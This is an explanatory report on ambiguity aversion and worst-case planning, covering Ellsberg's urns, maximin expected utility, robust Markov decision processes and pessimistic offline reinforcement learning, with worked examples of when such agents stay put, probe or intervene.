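# When uncertainty-averse agents control their environment rather than stay put

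## What uncertainty aversion is and what an agent can do about it

Uncertainty aversion, which economists also call ambiguity aversion, is a preference for options with known odds over options with unknown odds. Economists began studying it in people around 1960. Engineers now build something like it into planning software by having the program choose the plan that does best in the worst case the evidence allows. Here, "agent" covers both people and programs, and calling a program averse describes only how it ranks its options.

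Suppose a delivery robot crosses a yard every morning. The short route runs through a gate that is sometimes shut, and the robot has no information about how often. The long route always takes twenty minutes. A robot averse to unknown odds could keep taking the long route. It could also experiment, watching the gate for a few mornings and delivering some parcels late before it decides. Or it could change the yard by wedging the gate open. We need exact definitions of "unknown odds" and "worst case" to work out which of these worst-case reasoning favours, and under what conditions.

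### Ellsberg's urns

Uncertainty is called risk when the odds are known, as in roulette, and ambiguity when they are unknown. Daniel Ellsberg's examples of ambiguity include the performance of a new president and the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent. His paper *Risk, Ambiguity and the Savage Axioms* (1961) asked people to imagine two urns, each with 100 red and black balls. Urn I holds them in an unknown ratio, and Urn II holds 50 of each. A correct bet on the colour of the ball drawn pays 100 dollars.

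Most of the people Ellsberg asked did not care which colour they bet on, but they preferred to bet on Urn II for either colour. No set of probabilities fits both choices. Someone who prefers Urn II for red must think that red has less than an even chance in Urn I, and by the same reasoning must think the same of black, yet the two chances have to add up to one. Many people still chose Urn II for a bet on red when Ellsberg lowered its number of red balls to 49, so they were willing to accept slightly worse odds in order to know them.

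Ellsberg put these hypothetical questions largely to colleagues. The economists Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu gave the orthodox answers, but Leonard Savage made choices that break his own axioms of rational choice. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) report in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* that later experiments confirmed the typical pattern. They also correct the common view that the distinction comes from the economist Frank Knight. Knight separated "risk" from "uncertainty" in 1921, but he thought that people would form a probability estimate in either case and act on it, whereas Ellsberg's evidence was that many people do not.

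His other urn shows more clearly what people might be doing instead. It holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Adding yellow to both bets reverses the ranking, although yellow pays the same in each. The table gives the expected value of each bet, counting the prize as 6 units of utility. The best-guess values are for equal numbers of black and yellow balls, and the worst-case values are for the mix least favourable to each bet.

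| Bet wins on | Best guess | Worst case | Ellsberg's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Black | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red or yellow | 4 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Black or yellow | 4 | 4 | 4 |

All of these bets can end with no prize, so a rule based only on the worst *outcome* ranks them equally. The bets differ in their worst *expectation* over the mixes the urn might hold. Ellsberg's index is a weighted average of the two middle columns, with the weight $\rho$ on the best guess representing the person's confidence in it. The table uses $\rho = 1/4$. If the person draws some sample balls and confidence rises to $3/4$, the index for the bet on black rises from 0.5 to 1.5, closing most of the gap to red.

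### The maximin rule

The version of this idea that later theorists took up is due to Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that appeared as a journal article in 1989. The agent lists every probability distribution it considers possible. For each plan it works out the expected utility under each distribution and keeps only the lowest figure. Then it picks the plan whose lowest figure is highest. In symbols, the value of a plan $f$ is

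$$J(f) = \min_{P \in C} \int u(f)\, dP,$$

where $u$ is the utility of an outcome and $C$ is the set of distributions. This is the maximin rule.

How cautious the rule is depends on the set $C$. With utility equal to money, a bet on red from Urn I is worth nothing if $C$ contains every possible mix, but 40 dollars if the agent is sure that the urn holds between 40 and 60 red balls. The same bet on Urn II is worth 50 dollars. Ellsberg's index is a special case of the rule, because moving every distribution in the set a fraction $\rho$ of the way towards the best guess gives a smaller set whose worst case equals his weighted average.

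Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a decision maker ranks plans in this way exactly when the ranking meets five conditions, three of which are routine. The fourth, uncertainty aversion, requires that if an agent is indifferent between two plans, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. For example, someone who tosses a fair coin to decide whether to bet on red or on black from Urn I wins with probability one half whatever the urn contains, so this hedge removes the ambiguity that each bet has alone. The fifth, certainty-independence, requires that mixing each of two plans with the same sure payoff never reverses their order.

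In Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, the set $C$ is the same for every plan. The agent can choose bets that depend less on what it doesn't know, but its choices don't change what it knows or the urn itself. The formula doesn't yet cover watching the gate or wedging it open, because these require the agent to act more than once in a world that its actions affect.

### Repeated choices and the uncertainty set

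The usual model of repeated choice is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the agent is in some *state* (where the robot stands, say) and takes an *action*. The state and action together fix the odds of the next state, which are the *transition probabilities*, and the agent collects a *reward*. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. In the most general case it may use the whole history of states and actions, while a stationary policy looks only at the current state. With $r_0, r_1, r_2$ and so on for the rewards collected at successive steps, the value of a policy $\pi$ under transition probabilities $P$ is their expected discounted sum,

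$$R(\pi, P) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi, P}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, below one, makes later rewards count for less.

An ordinary MDP assumes that $P$ is known. A robust MDP replaces it with an *uncertainty set* $\mathcal{U}$, the collection of transition models that the agent treats as possible, and applies maximin:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}}\ R(\pi, P).$$

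Researchers often describe the inner minimum as the move of a hypothetical opponent called "nature", who sees the policy and picks the model under which it performs worst.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives a small example. From a starting state, one action leads to a good state with probability $p$ and to a bad state otherwise, and the other action has these odds swapped. The good state gives a reward of 1, the bad state gives 0, and both lead back to the start. Suppose the agent knows only that $p$ is either 0.1 or 0.9. If it always takes the same action, its chance of reaching the good state is 0.1 in the worst case. If it chooses by a fair coin toss at every visit, its chance is 0.5 for either value of $p$. This is the same as the red-or-black hedge on Urn I, except that the agent faces the choice repeatedly and can remember what happened.

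### Unknown constants and changing disturbances

Memory helps only if past outcomes carry information about the next step. Suppose first that $p$ never changes. The agent chooses its first action by coin toss, then repeats that action if it reached the good state and switches if it did not. Under either value of $p$, it now has a 0.9 chance of using the better action, so its guaranteed chance of success rises from 0.5 on the first attempt to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 on the second.

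Suppose instead that $p$ can change between visits. If it is 0.9 on the first visit and 0.1 on the second, the same rule succeeds on the second attempt only 18 percent of the time. An agent concerned with the worst case would do better to keep tossing the coin. Uncertainty about an unknown constant is *reducible*, because the agent can narrow it with more data. When a disturbance may change at every step, the uncertainty is *irreducible*, since past data can't determine the next value.

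Real situations often mix uncertainty that learning can reduce with uncertainty that it can't. Epstein and Schneider (2007) illustrate this with urns in *Learning Under Ambiguity*. Each urn holds five balls. A coin toss at the start decides whether one of them, the "coin ball", is black or white. The other four include at least one black and at least one white. If every draw comes from the same urn, and the ball is put back each time, an observer can expect to learn the proportion of black balls and should eventually treat the urn like one with known contents. In the harder version, a new administrator who knows nothing of earlier urns or draws replaces the other four balls every period. The coin ball is still worth learning about because its colour never changes.

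Before any learning, the chance of drawing black lies anywhere between 1/5 and 4/5. An observer who somehow became certain that the coin ball was black could narrow the range to between 2/5 and 4/5, but it would stay there even after a thousand draws. Epstein and Schneider describe such an agent as having learnt all she can, though ambiguity remains. They also allow the set of plausible beliefs to grow when new data are surprising given past experience.

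The literature on robust MDPs calls the two cases *static* and *dynamic* uncertainty. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), an overview with the same title as Grand-Clément's notes, credits these terms to Iyengar. Under static uncertainty, nature must make the same choice each time the agent returns to a given state and action, while under dynamic uncertainty it may choose again at every step. A planner can end up with the dynamic case unintentionally, because many methods rely on rectangular sets, which let nature choose again at each state and step.

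If the gate has a faulty latch that sticks on some fixed fraction of mornings, the robot's uncertainty is reducible, and it could learn a good deal by watching for a week. If a caretaker instead shuts the gate on whims that follow no stable pattern, the robot would deliver fewer parcels while watching and learn nothing useful, so it has to choose between the long route and the wedge. Even when uncertainty is reducible in principle, an agent may be wise to leave it alone, for example if the only way to find out whether a bridge will hold is to drive onto it.

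### Staying, probing and intervening

*Staying with the familiar* means choosing plans whose results vary little across the models in the uncertainty set, and leaving both the set and the world as they are. Ellsberg expected people who followed his rule to do this. The risks of a familiar routine feel known, while an innovation brings events that nobody has counted before, so the rule favours what he called "status quo" strategies. He added that confidence in the routine may be self-deceptive. An extreme form is to fall back on a default, such as stopping, whenever the possible models differ too much. Programs that learn offline, from a fixed dataset, can do little but stay with the familiar while they learn, and designers often make them pessimistic about whatever the data do not cover.

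*Probing* means giving up some immediate reward in order to learn. It leaves the world unchanged but shrinks the set of possible models by ruling out those that don't fit what the agent has seen.

*Intervening* changes the world so that fewer outcomes remain possible, whether or not the agent learns anything. With the wedge in place, the robot still doesn't know how often the gate used to shut, but it no longer needs to know. Making surroundings uniform is one form of intervention. A robot that could replace every gate in the yard with the same open archway would need to understand only one kind of passage. Modeling intervention mathematically requires a decision-dependent uncertainty set, whose size or shape depends on what the agent chooses, instead of the fixed set in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem.

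Many actions do two of these things at once. For example, pushing a gate to see whether it sticks may also loosen the hinge. One workable test is whether the agent would still benefit if it forgot everything it had observed while acting. If so, the action was at least partly an intervention.

### Ambiguity, risk and predictability

Risk aversion, a dislike of variable payoffs even when the odds are known, can produce behaviour that looks like ambiguity aversion. In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) score a risk-averse agent's option by its average reward minus a penalty for variance, and an ambiguity-averse agent's option by its average reward under the most pessimistic of several beliefs. They illustrate the difference with two boxes of marbles, one that pays zero for certain and one whose payoffs average zero with a variance of one. A risk-averse agent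 chooses the first box. An agent averse only to ambiguity is indifferent, because it knows all the odds. If some marbles in the second box have unknown payoffs, the ambiguity-averse agent chooses the first box, while the risk formula cannot be applied without the missing values.

The two aversions can also sit inside one model. Bäuerle and Rieder (2019), in *Markov Decision Processes under Ambiguity*, study an MDP governed by a fixed but unknown parameter $\vartheta$. Let $C_\pi(\vartheta)$ be the expected cost of a policy if the parameter is $\vartheta$, and let $\mu_0$ be the agent's initial belief about it. They rank policies by

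$$\frac{1}{k}\ln \int e^{k\,C_\pi(\vartheta)}\,\mu_0(d\vartheta),$$

with lower values better. (They write $\gamma$ for $k$.) For small $k$ this is roughly the average cost plus $k/2$ times the variance of $C_\pi$ *across parameter values*. Ordinary bad luck under a given parameter carries no penalty, since $C_\pi(\vartheta)$ has already averaged it out. As $k$ shrinks to zero the agent becomes a standard Bayesian, who averages over the unknown parameter and is neutral towards ambiguity. As $k$ grows without limit the agent approaches maximin, which is therefore the far end of a scale.

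A taste for predictability is a preference about observations and need not involve payoffs. Three offers distinguish it from ambiguity aversion and risk aversion. The first pays 100 dollars if a ball drawn from Urn II is red. The second pays 50 dollars whatever colour is drawn from Urn I. The third pays 45 dollars for a draw from an urn that contains only black balls. An agent averse only to ambiguity is indifferent between the first two, because both have known odds of payment and are worth 50 dollars on average. A risk-averse agent strictly prefers the second offer to the first, and has no reason to mind that the colour is unknown. Only an agent that values being able to predict what it will see would give up five dollars to take the third offer. Surprise-minimising agents, which are programs that earn reward for predictable observations, have this last preference, so even when one of them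 tidies or takes control of its surroundings, its behaviour is only indirect evidence about maximin.

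## Learning from a fixed dataset

A hospital that wants a better dosing rule may have years of patient records, but it can't let a half-trained program experiment on patients. Offline learning suits such cases because the program learns only from recorded states, actions, rewards and next states. The program can't probe or intervene while it learns, so this is where uncertainty aversion should be most likely to make an agent stay put. It mostly does, though an agent that "stays put" may still move a good deal.

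### Why rarely tried actions look too good

Estimates based on few records vary widely, and some are far too high. A greedy learner picks the action with the highest estimate, so it tends to pick these overestimated actions. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, show this for a single choice among several actions with noisy rewards. If the noise has variance one, the average reward over $N$ records of an action has variance $1/N$ around the action's true mean. If every action's true mean is zero, each estimate is right on average, but the highest estimate is above zero on average, and can be far above it if some action has only one record.

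An online learner soon corrects such a mistake because it tries the overrated action and receives less reward than it expected, but an offline learner never gets that correction. In problems with several steps, the error also spreads to the values of earlier actions, since the value of an action includes the estimated value of the best action available afterwards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an extreme case in Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of estimated values for state–action pairs. If a pair is missing from the dataset, its entry keeps its random starting value, and if that value happens to be high, the learner may treat it as a real prospect of reward.

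Suppose a dataset has 100 records of action A with an average reward of 0.6 and 4 records of action B with an average of 0.8, again with noise of variance one. A greedy learner picks B. But if A's true value is 0.6 and B's is only 0.5, B's average over four records will still be higher than A's average about 42 percent of the time.

A pessimistic learner subtracts a penalty from each option's average before choosing, and the penalty shrinks as records accumulate. With a penalty of $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ records, A scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 and B scores 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the learner picks A. Under the same true values, it would wrongly pick B only 16 percent of the time. But it would pick B if B had averaged 0.8 over 16 records, because B's penalty would then be 0.25 and its score 0.55.

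### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin and colleagues extend the same correction to tasks with many steps. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, handles a task of $H$ steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each, and it works backwards from the end. Nothing remains to be earned after step $H$, so the value of every state there is zero. At an earlier step $h$, the program already has an estimate $\hat V_{h+1}$ of what each state will be worth one step later. For every state $s$ and action $a$ it computes

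$$\hat Q_h(s,a) = \hat r_h(s,a) + \hat{\mathbb{E}}\left[\hat V_{h+1}(s') \mid s,a\right] - \Gamma_h(s,a).$$

The first two terms are the estimated immediate reward and the estimated value of the next state $s'$, both computed from the dataset, and the third is the penalty. The program limits the result to between zero and the largest reward still obtainable. Then it chooses the action with the highest $\hat Q_h$ in each state, records that value as $\hat V_h(s)$, and moves back one step.

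The penalty has to be large enough that, with probability at least $1-\xi$, it exceeds the error in the first two terms for all states, actions and steps at once. The final figures are then lower bounds on what the policy will really earn. When the states and actions are few enough to count, a suitable penalty is

$$\Gamma_h(s,a) = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N_h(s,a) + 1}},$$

where $N_h(s,a)$ is the number of times the dataset shows action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$. The scale $\beta$ grows with the length of the task, the number of state–action pairs and the confidence required. Online learners often *add* a term of this kind, as a bonus that draws them towards things they haven't tried. Pessimistic value iteration uses the same function with its sign flipped.

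Working backwards carries each penalty to the decisions that lead up to it. If a corridor with a thousand records leads only to a room with three, the program penalizes the corridor too.

Jin and colleagues prove that the policy $\hat\pi$ found in this way falls short of the best policy $\pi^*$ by at most

$$V_1^{\pi^*}(s) - V_1^{\hat\pi}(s) \le 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\Gamma_1(s_1,a_1) + \cdots + \Gamma_H(s_H,a_H)\right],$$

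whenever the penalties do exceed the errors. The right-hand side is twice the total penalty that the *best* policy would meet on its way through the real environment. Penalties anywhere else don't enter.

The reason is easiest to see with one step. Suppose each action's estimated value is within its penalty of the true value. The action the pessimistic learner chooses is then worth at least its penalised estimate, which is at least as high as the best action's penalised estimate. The best action's penalised estimate is at most two penalties below its true value, one for the error in the estimate and one for the subtraction. If A is the best action in the example with A and B, the pessimistic learner therefore loses at most 0.2, however poor the data on B. The greedy learner could lose 0.6, the sum of the two possible errors.

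### What it means for data to cover a policy

A dataset *covers* a policy if it holds plenty of records of the states and actions that the policy would visit. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, survey several ways to measure this. The simplest is

$$C_\pi = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^D(s,a)},$$

where $d^\pi$ is the share of its time, suitably discounted, that policy $\pi$ spends on each state–action pair, and $d^D$ is that pair's share of the data. If a policy spends 20 percent of its time on something that makes up 1 percent of the data, its coefficient is at least 20. If it ever does something the data omit, the coefficient is infinite.

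Guarantees for learners that trust their point estimates need good coverage of *every* policy the learner might pick, since the learner could overestimate any of them by chance. Such coverage is often impossible. In a tree where each choice leads to a new branch, with two actions at each of 20 steps, some policy has a coefficient $C_\pi$ of at least $2^{20}$, or about a million, whatever the dataset. With pessimism, the data need to cover only one policy well. In the version that Jiang and Xie present, the learned policy does as well as any other policy $\pi$, up to an error proportional to $\sqrt{C_\pi/n}$, where $n$ is the number of records. The guarantee is therefore useful even when the data don't cover the best policy, provided that they cover a good one.

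This part of the theory is now fairly mature. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes as settled how much data model-based offline learning needs in the worst case. But theory can't supply missing records. In *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, Steier (2025) calls offline coverage "inherited" because whoever collected the data fixed it in advance. If the coverage coefficient is infinite, no method can reliably improve the policy without further assumptions. If coverage is merely poor, Steier recommends holding back the new policy until more data arrive.

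### Why no action lowers the penalty

$N_h(s,a)$ counts records in the dataset, so it stays the same throughout planning. When the program evaluates a plan, it subtracts the same penalty each time the plan enters a given poorly recorded state, even though a real agent would have learnt something on the first visit.

Under this rule, spending a morning watching the gate delays a parcel without reducing any penalty, so the delivery robot has no reason to do it. Wedging the gate open doesn't reduce any penalty either, and can help only by taking the robot to states that already have low penalties. A pessimistic offline agent therefore treats its uncertainty about a state as a fixed deduction from the reward there, and avoids the state unless the reward is large enough to make up for it. This behavior depends on the dataset being fixed as well as on worst-case reasoning. If the agent expected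 to learn from new data as it acted, watching the gate could be worthwhile.

Keeping to familiar states also differs from repeating the usual behaviour. Jin and colleagues point out that their algorithm can outperform whoever produced the data. If the data contain a common action with poor results and a less common one with good results, the algorithm chooses the less common one, provided it was recorded often enough.

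### When the gain is worth the penalty

Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, show how far a pessimistic agent will go beyond its data. Both learn a model of the environment from the dataset and then plan inside the model. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, wanted their agent to be able to leave the recorded behaviour, which may have been poor or aimed at a different task. They replace the reward with

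$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a),$$

where $u$ is an estimate of the model's error and $\lambda$ sets its price. If $u$ is never too small, a policy's return under this reward is a lower bound on its real return. It follows that the chosen policy earns at least as much as any rival, less twice the rival's accumulated penalty. An unfamiliar route with a large enough advantage therefore wins.

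Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 per step where it is. A two-step passage that the data barely cover gives no reward and carries a penalty of 3 per step. The passage leads to a well-recorded area that gives a reward of 2 per step. With $T$ steps left and no discounting, staying is worth $T$ and crossing is worth $2(T-2) - 6$, so MOPO's agent crosses if more than ten steps remain.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) instead labels a state–action pair "known" if it can guarantee that the model is accurate there to within a set tolerance, and "unknown" otherwise. In the planning model, every unknown pair leads to a state named HALT, which the agent never leaves and where it collects a large negative reward at each step. If the passage counts as unknown, MOReL's agent won't cross it however long the task. Known pairs can include some that were never recorded, because the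 model may generalise reliably to states close to those in the data. Kidambi and colleagues prove that, with enough data, their method does at least about as well as the recorded behaviour. It matched or set the best results of its day in 12 of 20 benchmark settings.

All this depends on a good estimate of the model's error. Yu and colleagues assume one in their proofs but use a heuristic in practice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which presents both methods as standard examples, explains that the usual heuristic is to train several models and measure how much they disagree. The aim is to penalise uncertainty that more data would have resolved, but not ordinary randomness. The resulting estimates can be wrong. According to *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026), which still uses MOPO's penalty, MOPO often fails to recover expert-level performance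 even when the dataset contains it.

### Staying with the familiar can take constant action

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained offline learners on deliberately wrong rewards. One of their tasks uses a simulated one-legged robot, the hopper, which should move forward fast without falling. They replaced the recorded rewards with zeros, random numbers, or the negatives of the true rewards. The resulting policies often beat the behaviour that produced the data, and in some cases policies that learnt from the true rewards.

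This happens because each recording stops when the hopper falls, so the data do not show what happens afterwards, and a pessimistic learner assigns low value to any course of action that leads outside the data. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately maximises whatever reward it has, subject to staying within the data over the long run. Their proof covers MOPO, MOReL and several other methods. Simple imitation lacks this property, because an imitator copies actions in the data even when they lead towards a recording's early end. A pessimistic planner, by contrast, looks ahead and heads for states from which it can stay within the data.

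They trained about 16,000 agents. On the hopper and a two-legged walker, the two algorithms proven to be pessimistic kept the robot upright for longer regardless of the reward. The failures also support the explanation. On a third robot, the half-cheetah, every recording had the same length, so surviving within the data did not distinguish good behaviour from bad, and learners with wrong rewards mostly did no better than the recorded behaviour. More varied data also weakened the effect because it offered more ways to survive, some of them bad.

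A hopper has to correct its balance all the time to remain in familiar states, because it falls over if it does nothing. This suggests that a pessimistic learner is likely to control its environment if the recorded behaviour did so. Suppose the delivery robot learns from the logs of an operator who wedged the gate open every morning. The logs contain hundreds of trips through an open gate and none where the gate was left alone. Leaving the gate alone now leads to unrecorded states, so a pessimistic learner will wedge it open. If the operator had always taken the long route, the same algorithm would take the long route and never touch the gate.

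This is an inference from the bounds above, and none of these papers tests it directly. The agent in the example also has an unusual reason for intervening. It wedges the gate because it has good data on the result, and it would do so even if a wedged gate were no more predictable than a free one.

The nearest evidence comes from *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Swamy and colleagues, 2024), which used pessimism to keep a learner close to an expert's demonstrations. In its example, the expert always turns left in a branching tree. A pessimistic learner gives "right" the lowest possible value because right turns never appear in the data, so it follows the expert without searching the other branches. On simulated robots, the method matched expert performance with less practice than earlier methods. Those learners also gathered new data between rounds of training,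 so the result supports only the general tendency to follow recorded expertise.

### Is pessimism the best rule offline?

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, challenged the idea that theory singles out pessimism. They consider a single choice among $k$ actions and score each action by

$$\hat\mu_i + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}},$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is its average recorded reward and $n_i$ its number of records. A negative $\alpha$ gives a pessimistic rule, zero a greedy rule, and a positive $\alpha$ an optimistic one. They judge a rule by its *regret*, which is the expected gap between the best action's true mean and that of the action chosen. Their theorem is that every rule in a broad range of $\alpha$, on both sides of zero, has the smallest possible worst-case regret up to a constant and a logarithmic factor.

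The earlier example, again with 100 records of A and 4 of B, shows why. The table gives the chance that each rule, with $\alpha$ of −1, 0 or 1, chooses the wrong action when B is truly slightly worse than A and when it is slightly better.

| Rule | Wrong if B is worse by 0.1 | Wrong if B is better by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 16% | 72% |
| Greedy | 42% | 42% |
| Optimistic | 72% | 16% |

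Pessimism does well if the rarely tried action is bad and poorly if it is good, and optimism does the reverse. Across gaps of all sizes, the largest expected loss is about 0.09 for the greedy rule and about 0.21 for the other two. The theorem ignores such constant-factor differences. Four records are too few to estimate B accurately, whichever rule is used. Xiao and colleagues also prove that no rule comes within a constant factor of the best achievable regret in every environment.

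They find reasons to favour pessimism, though. Pessimism needs good records of only one good action, while optimism needs good records of all the bad ones. As the number of actions grows, the first condition becomes much easier to meet than the second. If the actions with ample records are chosen at random, pessimism has a better regret guarantee than optimism with probability at least $1 - 1/k$, and actual performance followed the same trend in simulations.

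Pessimism also does best when regret is divided by how hard it is to predict the best action's value from the data. By that measure, it is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, while greedy and optimistic rules can do arbitrarily worse. This largely reconciles the result with that of Jin and colleagues, whose proof that pessimism is optimal compares the shortfall with the uncertainty along the best policy's path. Their criterion makes allowance for a learner that misses a good policy the data barely cover, and plain worst-case regret does not.

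Gabbianelli, Papini and Neu (2022), in *Online Learning with Off-Policy Feedback*, defend pessimism on similar grounds without claiming to settle the dispute. In their setting, an opponent sets the rewards each round, and the learner sees only the reward of an action that another policy chose. If the learner biases its reward estimates slightly downward, the bound on its regret against any comparison policy depends on how well the observed actions cover that policy. The best bound they could derive for a standard method without the bias depends on the least-observed action, even when the comparison policy never uses it. A designer who has good records of a decent policy, and mainly wants to avoid doing worse than it, has a clear reason to choose pessimism.

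The choice between reward and regret matters here as well. Suppose one action is worth exactly 0.5 and another anything from 0.2 to 0.8. Maximin over expected reward picks the first. Both actions have a worst-case regret of 0.3, and a fair coin toss between them lowers it to 0.15. An agent whose preferences satisfy Gilboa and Schmeidler's conditions ranks plans by their lowest expected reward, so its preferences already make it pessimistic about whatever its data leave open. The finding that greedy and optimistic rules do as well on regret as pessimistic ones gives such an agent no reason to change.

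## Planning against a set of possible worlds

A pessimistic offline learner treats what it doesn't know as a fixed penalty on each state. Robust planning instead represents the uncertainty as a set of possible models, so a plan can include finding out which model is true, or changing the world so that the differences between them no longer matter. Whether maximin favours either kind of plan depends on which models the set contains and whether the agent already has a safe option.

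### The robust Bellman equation

An ordinary planner for an MDP relies on the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a state equal to the reward for the best action there plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. This lets a program assemble a long plan from one-step decisions. The robust version adds a minimum:

$$V(s) = \max_{a}\ \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)}\ \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p}\left[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\right],$$

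where $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ is the set of odds for the next state $s'$ that the planner considers possible after action $a$ in state $s$. For each action, the planner finds the odds that make the bracket lowest on average, and then it takes the action whose lowest figure is highest. If the task has a fixed number of steps, it works backwards from the end, as pessimistic value iteration does, with a minimum over the set in place of the subtracted penalty. If the task has no fixed end, it starts from any guess at $V$ and applies the right-hand side again and again, and each round multiplies the remaining error by $\gamma$ or less.

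Iyengar's *Robust dynamic programming* (technical report 2002, journal article 2005) proved that the solution is the highest worst-case value any policy can reach. The agent can do just as well with a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. Iyengar builds the sets from data by including every distribution consistent with the recorded transitions at a chosen confidence level, so a rarely tried action gets a wide set.

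Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, also worried that the best plan for an MDP can be very sensitive to errors in its estimated probabilities. Their earlier conference paper, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2003), gave a robust algorithm with the same worst-case complexity as the ordinary one. In three simulation runs with sets at 95 percent confidence, Iyengar found that the robust plan performed about 15 percent worse than the ordinary plan when the estimates were right, but its worst case was more than 2.5 times as good. Neufeld, Sester and Šikić (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes Under Model Uncertainty*, extended the equation to problems with infinitely many states, such as choosing a portfolio of shares. Their robust portfolios beat the ordinary ones when markets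 were volatile or falling.

### What a rectangular set assumes

The equation gives the right answer only if the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning that nature's choice in one state or on one visit never limits its choices elsewhere. As a quick check, Grand-Clément suggests looking for an unknown number that affects the odds in two different states. Suppose the delivery robot's yard has two gates with the same model of faulty latch. A set that reflects this fact isn't rectangular, because a high failure rate at one gate implies a high rate at the other. A planner with a rectangular set lets nature choose the two rates separately, so it expects to learn nothing about one gate by watching the other.

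Iyengar uses Ellsberg's second urn (30 red balls and 60 black or yellow) to show that rectangular sets can give odd results. Someone draws a ball, tells the agent whether it is yellow, and later reveals its colour. The chance of red is 1/3 whatever the mix. But a rectangular set allows one mix for the first announcement and another for the second. With no black balls, the chance of "not yellow" is only 1/3. With 60 black balls, a ball that is not yellow has only a 1/3 chance of being red. Multiplying these chances gives a worst-case chance of 1/9 for red, which no single mix could produce.

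In Iyengar's examples, the assumption of fresh choices is reasonable for a driver who returns to the same junction after the traffic has had time to change. It is less reasonable for a data network, which sends packets through the same node so quickly that conditions there have probably stayed the same.

Iyengar also proved that if a policy depends only on the current state, its worst case is the same whether the odds can change at every visit to a state or must stay constant. Only an agent with memory can do better when the odds are constant, so a planner who assumes they can change gives up the benefit of learning.

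Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, object that rectangular sets let every unknown take its worst value at once, which rarely happens. They allow only a limited number of departures from the best estimate. If those departures are fixed in advance, finding the best plan is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. The problem is tractable if the departures are chosen step by step and the agent sees each one when it happens. Designers therefore have a computational reason to prefer sets that allow a new choice at each step, and when a robust planner never probes its environment, the cause may be its set rather than the maximin rule.

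### A known job, a new job and a device

Here is an example made up for this report. An agent has ten days of work ahead. Its known job pays 5 a day. A new job pays either 2 every day or 9 every day. The agent doesn't know the odds, but it would learn which after one day there. It can change jobs each morning. On any morning, it can also buy a device for 10 that fixes the new job's pay at 7 a day from then on.

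| Plan | Total if the new job pays 2 | Total if it pays 9 | Worst case | Mean at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the known job | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Try a day, return if it is bad | 47 | 90 | 47 | 68.5 |
| Buy the device at once | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Try a day, buy the device if it is bad | 55 | 90 | 55 | 72.5 |

A maximin planner buys the device at once. An expected-value planner who thinks the two pay rates are equally likely tries the new job first, and buys the device only if the first day is bad. Ambiguity aversion here makes the agent intervene without first finding out whether it needs to, but doesn't keep it in the known job, which both planners leave. The purchase reduces the possible pay rates from two to one, a simple example of paying to shrink an uncertainty set, which optimisation researchers study.

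The trial might save the agent from buying a device it doesn't need, but only if the job is good. Maximin compares the plans where the job is bad, and there the trial means getting 2 instead of 7 for one day. Even over 100 days, a maximin agent still buys at once, because that guarantees 690 while trying first guarantees 685. It gives up 210 in the good case to avoid losing 5 in the bad one, which many people would consider a poor trade-off.

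The horizon does affect whether the device is worth buying. The device adds 2 a day to what the known job pays, so it recovers its price only if more than five days remain. With four days left, a maximin agent would keep the known job.

### When information is worth nothing to maximin

Without the device, the agent's choice is between keeping the known job, which guarantees 50, and trying the new one for a day, which guarantees 47. Maximin stays put, and no cleverer schedule of trials would change its mind. Suppose a known option is worth $K$ in every possible world, and that in at least one of those worlds, $w^*$, no plan earns more than $K$. Then for any plan $\pi$ at all,

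$$\min_{w} V(\pi, w)\ \le\ V(\pi, w^*)\ \le\ K,$$

where $V(\pi, w)$ is what the plan earns on average in world $w$. The first step holds because a plan's worst case can't be better than its result in one particular world, and the second because nothing beats $K$ in $w^*$. The known option guarantees $K$, so no plan has a higher worst case. This covers plans that experiment, toss coins or remember everything. A plan that sacrifices anything in $w^*$ for the sake of information has a strictly lower worst case than the known option.

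The proof doesn't show that maximin rejects free information. If the new job paid either 5 or 9, the agent would lose nothing by trying it, even in the bad case, so maximin would rank trying and staying equally. An agent that broke such ties by comparing the better cases would try the job.

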